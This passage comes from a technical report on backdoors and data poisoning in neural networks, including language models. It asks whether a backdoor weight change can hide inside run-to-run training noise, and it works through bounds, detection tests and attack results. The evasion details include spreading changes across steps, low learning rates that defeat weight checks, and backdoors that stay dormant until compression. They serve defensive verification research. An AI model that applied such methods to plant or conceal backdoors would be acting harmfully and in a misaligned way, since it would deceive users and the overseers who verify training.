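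Backdoors also appear harder to plant under private training. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, 2020) found that many poisoning attacks work much less well when the trainer clips gradients. *Amulet* (2025), a paper on how machine-learning defences interact, reported that private training suppressed a backdoor in a three-billion-weight model when few records were poisoned. In the *GOAT* experiments, attackers who cheated at randomly chosen steps failed to plant a backdoor. The successful attackers poisoned consecutive batches until the backdoor worked, and started again if it faded.

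*Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) found in experiments that private training reduced the effect of backdoors, but how much depended on the noise, the clipping norm and other training settings. The paper also suggests that under heavy noise, tight clipping and a low learning rate, a model may barely learn the ordinary images yet still learn a striking, repeated trigger.

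Jin and colleagues, whose backdoors needed changes far larger than the replay error, also used a trusted processor and hidden random checks. But they gave each block, a short stretch of training steps for a few layers, its own tolerance and kept no running total. They also didn't test a change split among many blocks. In one of their setups, the model trains on 2,048 examples in batches of 16, with eight steps per block, so each layer passes through only 16 blocks. If a change were a hundred times too large for one block's tolerance, splitting it 16 ways would help an attacker little. A run of 100,000 steps would have 12,500 blocks per layer, and without a limit on the total, the same change could be split to fit within their tolerances.

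## Whether a backdoor can fit inside run-to-run noise

A trainer can spread a weight change over thousands of steps, but the total change must still produce a working backdoor. For simple models of the network and the noise, we can calculate the smallest change that produces a backdoor and the largest change that a verifier's test can miss.

### The smallest change that shifts an output

Take one layer of a network, which multiplies a list of incoming numbers, a (its activations), by a weight matrix W. The attacker wants the trigger to shift the layer's output by D, so they need a change ΔW for which ΔW × a = D. Multiplying a vector by ΔW makes it at most ‖ΔW‖ times as long, where ‖ΔW‖ is the L2 size of the change. The length of D can therefore be at most ‖ΔW‖ × |a|, which means that

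‖ΔW‖ ≥ |D| / |a|.

In the earlier BadEdit example, the trigger's activations were (1, 2), with length √5, and the attacker wanted to add (5, 0) to the output. The smallest edit that does this has size 5/√5, or about 2.24. The edit in that example, a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (0, 0), has exactly this size.

An attacker who can choose a trigger that produces large activations, as in OneFlip, needs a smaller weight change.

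### The cost of sparing ordinary inputs

A backdoor also has to leave the outputs for ordinary inputs unchanged, which can make the smallest possible edit much larger. Suppose an ordinary input has activations (1, 1). The edit with rows (1, 2) and (0, 0) would add 3 to its output. The smallest edit that leaves this output unchanged and still adds 5 for the trigger has rows (−5, 5) and (0, 0). It adds −5 + 10 = 5 for the trigger and −5 + 5 = 0 for the ordinary input, but its L2 size is 7.07, more than three times the original minimum.

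If the output must stay the same for a set of ordinary inputs, ΔW can act only on a⊥, the part of a that is orthogonal to all their activations. The minimum size of ΔW then rises to |D| / |a⊥|. If 99% of the squared length of a lies in directions that ordinary activations cover, a⊥ is a tenth as long as a, and the attacker needs a change ten times as large. If ordinary activations cover every direction, any change to that layer alters the output for at least one ordinary input.

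Keeping the outputs on ordinary inputs exactly the same doesn't require a larger weight change if the trigger's activations are already at right angles to ordinary ones. Real attackers can tolerate small changes in these outputs, because a classifier's answer stays the same if its scores move only slightly. The smallest weight change they need is usually between |D| / |a| and |D| / |a⊥|.

### Deep networks and compression

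*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, by Bethan Evans and Jared Tanner, extends the single-layer formula to a layer inside a deep network. They first work backwards from the wanted final outputs to the outputs the edited layer would have to produce. The smallest change to that layer is then

ΔW = ΔZ × A⁺,

where each column of ΔZ is the shift the layer needs for one input, the columns of A are the activations for the same inputs, and A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A, a generalized form of 1/A. With a single input, the size of this change is |D| / |a|. With many inputs, A⁺ can be very large along directions in which the activations hardly vary. If the wanted outputs depend on those directions, the change has to be large too, which is the same cost that an attacker pays for sparing ordinary inputs.

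The formula is exact only if the later layers are locally invertible, meaning small changes in the final output can be traced back to the edited layer. Some common operations, such as pooling, are not locally invertible. When the later layers include them, the formula can still give a change that works, but not necessarily the smallest one.

Evans and Tanner tested the formula on a five-layer network that sorted points into four classes. The calculated minimum change needed to move one point into another class ranged from 0.104 in the fourth layer to 0.421 in the first. They then trained each layer separately to make the same switch while keeping the change small. Every successful change was larger than the calculated minimum, by 6% to almost 300%.

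An attacker who can edit several layers may need a smaller weight change. No exact formula exists for this case, but the minimum can't be higher than for one layer, because the attacker can leave the other layers unchanged. The single-layer formula, applied to the best layer, therefore gives an upper bound on the minimum change for an attacker who can edit the whole network.

To find the least they could need, Evans and Tanner use two quantities. The margin γ is the gap between the model's top score and the next one. L is the most that the list of scores can move per unit of weight change. Any change that switches the model's answer must have an L2 size of at least

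γ / (√2 × L).

For one image in a ResNet-18, the margin was 2.55 and L was about 564, so the bound is 0.0032. Pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero, changed the network's answer only after moving the weights by about 0.09, almost 30 times as far. A change optimized for that image might have worked with a much smaller move. The bound is also only an estimate, because Evans and Tanner calculated L from the network's slope at particular weights, and the slope can be steeper nearby. It also covers only one image, while a useful backdoor has to work on many triggered images without changing the answers for other images.

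They apply the theory to backdoors that stay dormant until someone compresses the model. In a ResNet-18 trained with a fifth of its data poisoned, the trigger succeeded on 10.0% of CIFAR-10 images before compression, no better than chance. Compressing the last layer's weight matrix from rank 10 to rank 8 (rank is the number of independent rows) raised the success rate to 98.4% and lowered clean accuracy only from 93.7% to 93.3%. The theory can also show how much compression is safe for a given input. For the language model Phi-2, an approximate version of the exact formula suggested that compression from rank 2,560 to about 1,900 would not change the answers on the samples tested. The more conservative lower bound gave about 2,100.

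To detect such a backdoor, a tolerance check has to catch the poisoned training, which would give different weights from a replay on the declared clean data. It doesn't have to catch the weight change that activates the backdoor, because the user makes that change.

### How small a change a test can detect

Suppose the released weights differ from the recomputed ones only by run-to-run noise, an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation s in each of d weights. The squared L2 distance between them then has a mean of ds² and a standard deviation of s²√(2d) across honest runs.

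A backdoor change of size c adds c² to the squared distance on average. In a test of total distance, it therefore stands out by

c² / (s²√(2d))

standard deviations. If c and s stay the same, a model with 100 times as many weights makes this number ten times smaller.

A verifier who knew the direction of the change could ignore the noise in every other direction. The noise along that direction has a standard deviation of s, so the change would stand out by c/s standard deviations, regardless of how many weights the model had. Verifiers don't usually know the direction, but they can test parts of the model separately. If the whole change lies within a part with m weights, m replaces d in the formula for total distance.

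### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a model has a billion weights (d = 10⁹) with noise of s = 10⁻⁵ in each, so the total noise has size s√d, or about 0.32. An attacker wants to shift one output of a layer by 5. The layer has 4,096 inputs, each of typical size 1, so |a| = √4,096 = 64. The smallest weight change that produces this shift has size 5/64, or about 0.078, and is confined to the row of 4,096 weights that produces that output.

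| Test | Honest result | Result with the backdoor | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total distance, with a tolerance of three times the noise (0.95) | 0.316 | 0.326 | Accept |
| Total distance, calibrated exactly | 0.316, varying by about 0.000007 | 0.326 | Reject |
| Distance within the affected row | 0.00064 | 0.078 | Reject |
| Difference along the known direction | about 0.00001 | 0.078 | Reject |

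The backdoor change is a quarter as large as the noise and raises the total distance by 3%. With the threefold tolerance, the attacker could make a change of 0.89 and still pass, which is more than eleven times the size the backdoor needs. The tenfold safety factor that Nguyen and colleagues use would allow an even larger change.

An exactly calibrated test would easily reject the change, because random errors in a billion weights average out. The total distance hardly varies between honest runs, so a 3% increase is about 1,365 standard deviations. To stay within three standard deviations, a change would have to be smaller than about 0.004, roughly a twentieth of the size the backdoor needs.

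Testing rows is even more effective, because the altered row is 122 times as far from its recomputed value as an honest row would be. The verifier doesn't have to know which row to suspect, because a billion weights make up about 244,000 rows of this length, and checking them all takes little time. The largest-difference test would also work, because each weight in the altered row moves by about 0.0012, while the largest honest error among a billion weights is about 0.00006.

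An attacker who shifts many outputs could spread the change over many rows. If the change is a rank-one edit, the verifier can check the matrix's largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix of noise from an honest run, this value is about 2s√4,096, or 0.0013. A rank-one edit of size 0.078 would raise it about sixtyfold.

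If the attacker could instead spread the change evenly over all billion weights, each would move by only a quarter of s. No single row would stand out, but the total-distance test would work as well as before, as long as the verifier knew the size of the noise precisely enough.

### How real training noise differs

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how far training runs of a language model with 1 billion weights drift apart when they share the same code, data, data order and starting weights. The relative L2 distance between runs was 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ after one step and about 0.02 after 100 steps. They also repeated one complete pretraining run of 69,369 steps twice. The three final models were between 1.32 and 1.34 apart, while runs with different seeds were 1.42 apart, so run-to-run noise was about 94% as large as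 seed variation by the end of training.

The worked example assumes far less noise than this. If its weights have a typical size of 0.02, an error of 10⁻⁵ in each gives a relative distance of 0.0005. That falls between the values Chang and colleagues measured after 1 step and after 100, so the example resembles a short replay. For a full repeat of pretraining, a relative distance of 1.34 would mean an error of about 0.027 in each weight. The same backdoor change of 0.078 would then be much harder to find:

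| Test | Standard deviations, short replay | Standard deviations, full repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Total distance | about 1,365 | 0.0002 |
| Affected row | about 670,000 | 0.09 |
| Known direction | about 7,800 | 2.9 |

If the verifier repeated the full training run, the noise would be thousands of times larger than the backdoor's change to the weights, so an attacker wouldn't have to imitate the noise. Neither the total distance between the two sets of weights nor the difference in the affected row would give the verifier useful evidence. Even the exact direction of the change would give only moderate evidence.

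Removing most of the rounding differences might not help much. Summers and Dinneen found that a tiny change to one starting weight produced nearly as much variation between finished models as all other sources combined. The verifier has to remove every difference or keep the replay short.

Even in a short replay, real noise doesn't fully match the model's assumptions, partly because its size can vary with the hardware. After 100 steps, the distance between runs on two different machines with the same type of GPU was 7% larger than the distance between two runs on one machine. For a second pair of runs on different machines, it was 2% larger. The backdoor in the worked example adds 3% to the total distance, so a verifier who had calibrated on a single machine might attribute the increase to the hardware. A test of the affected row would still work, because it doesn't depend on differences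 of a few percent.

Noise is also uneven across a model. After the first step, between 93 and 96 of the model's 99 weight tensors (the arrays that hold its weights) differed between runs. The others, which hold normalization weights in the last blocks, were identical. A single tolerance for the whole model would allow changes to those normalization weights where honest training had produced none.

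The model also treats errors in different weights as independent, but training can amplify some combinations of errors more than others. If the total noise in the worked example stayed at 0.32 but fell along only 1,000 directions, the squared distance would vary by about 4.5% between honest runs. The backdoor would then stand out by 1.4 standard deviations in the total-distance test, instead of 1,365. However, a verifier who knew those directions could look outside them, where no honest noise would hide the change.

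Learning which directions are noisy takes many untampered training runs, and each one takes a lot of computing. Chang and colleagues needed about 745 GPU-hours on H200s to repeat their 1-billion-weight pretraining run once, or four days on a machine with eight GPUs. They cite another group's 7-billion-weight models, which took about 15,000 GPU-hours each on older A100s. A few repeats can show how large the noise is in each layer, but they can't reveal all the correlations among a billion weights.

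Even when a verifier repeats the full training run, it is also difficult to compare the two models' behaviour. Chang and colleagues gave their models the same kind of safety training and tested them with 3,212 jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model comply with a harmful request. They scored how closely two models agreed on which prompts worked, where 1 means perfect agreement apart from sampling error. Two models built on the same pretraining run scored 0.985. Models built on separate pretraining runs with the same seed scored 0.844, barely above the 0.814 for runs with different seeds. If a released model complies with a prompt that the verifier's copy refuses, the difference may therefore come entirely from run-to-run noise.

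### Properties for a verifier to test

A weight change that looked like honest noise would have to match it in more than total size. A verifier can check at least four properties of the difference between the released and recomputed weights:

- Its total size should lie within the range of honest repeats. A distance that is unusually small also deserves an explanation.
- Its size in each layer and row should match honest repeats, and weights that never differ in honest repeats should not differ here.
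- Its largest entries should be no larger than usual, and extreme values no more common.
- Its correlations should look like those of honest noise. An unusually large singular value, or differences that point the same way in many separate stretches, would need investigation.

SciCheck already uses some statistics of this kind. Nguyen and colleagues record the size of the gradient in each layer, along with its skewness (how lopsided the values are) and kurtosis (how common extreme values are). They compute these during training, but a verifier could apply the same measures to the weight difference after a replay.

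Passing these tests wouldn't prove that a model has no backdoor. Even thousands of summary numbers leave nearly all possible directions in a billion-weight model unchecked. Choudhary and colleagues proved that, if Sparse PCA is as hard as researchers believe, some weak changes masked by Gaussian noise would escape every efficient test.

Real backdoors may still leave recognizable patterns. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a statistical test meant to identify the exact trigger word from the changes fine-tuning made to a language model's weights. The researchers fixed the test's rules, then ran it on trigger designs they invented afterwards and on two other model architectures. They had settled part of the method using one of these architectures and adopted another rule after a run on the other, so neither was entirely new to the test. They also tried to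 camouflage some of the backdoors, which in one model destroyed the backdoor completely, so hiding a change can conflict with keeping it effective.

### No published backdoor matched to training noise

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a backdoor optimized to match the measured noise of repeated training runs. Choudhary and colleagues did not match their masking noise to training noise. Yao and colleagues required an attacker to stay within the measured distribution of honest errors, but the attacker altered a model's calculations on one input instead of its weights.

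*Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing a backdoor hidden among honest training results. In its scheme, a client sends the same stretch of training to several cloud companies and compares the models they return. A backdoored model should stand out because honest companies should return similar models. In the main image tests, 8 of 16 servers planted backdoors, and the method classified 239 of 240 servers correctly over 15 experiments.

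Those results relied on comparing the models' behaviour, mainly with Zest, which compares how two models label many partly masked copies of the same images. Jia and colleagues also tried comparing weights directly, but an attacker could defeat this by training with a lower learning rate. The backdoored weights then stayed so close to the starting checkpoint that their distances from other models overlapped with the distances between honest models. Zest still separated backdoored models from honest ones. It also separated them when the attacker trained a backdoored model to imitate a clean one on masked images, even if the attacker knew which images the client would use.

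Jia and colleagues showed that a backdoor can fit within the range of weight distances between honest models, but not that it can fit within run-to-run noise. The honest servers used different seeds, so their models differed much more than exact repeats would. The attacker succeeded by changing the weights very little, and a verifier who replayed that stretch of training with the same seed would notice that the weights had changed too little. The researchers also counted any success rate above chance as an attack, so some of the backdoors they included were weak.

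In their experiments, the method also needed about six honest servers to stay above 95% accuracy, so a statistical test may need a similar number of honest runs. Six complete pretraining runs of Chang and colleagues' 1-billion-weight model would take about 4,500 GPU-hours. Short stretches of training would take far fewer and also produce less noise. In Jia and colleagues' tests, honest models varied more early in training, and a tenfold higher learning rate made them vary so much that the method could no longer reliably identify the honest group.

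Jin and colleagues made the most direct comparison so far between backdoor size and replay error, and found that the backdoors were several orders of magnitude larger. They call their result a lower bound, but finding a change that works doesn't rule out smaller ones. In Evans and Tanner's five-layer network, changes found by training were up to about four times the true minimum. An overshoot of that size wouldn't close the gap, though nobody has measured how far such searches overshoot in large models.

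Jin and colleagues also looked for the shortest change, not the one that most resembled the noise of honest training. Replay error grew with the number of steps even in their short stretches of fine-tuning. In Chang and colleagues' pretraining runs, the distance grew almost 8,000-fold between the first step and the hundredth, so a large gap over a few steps could disappear within a few hundred.
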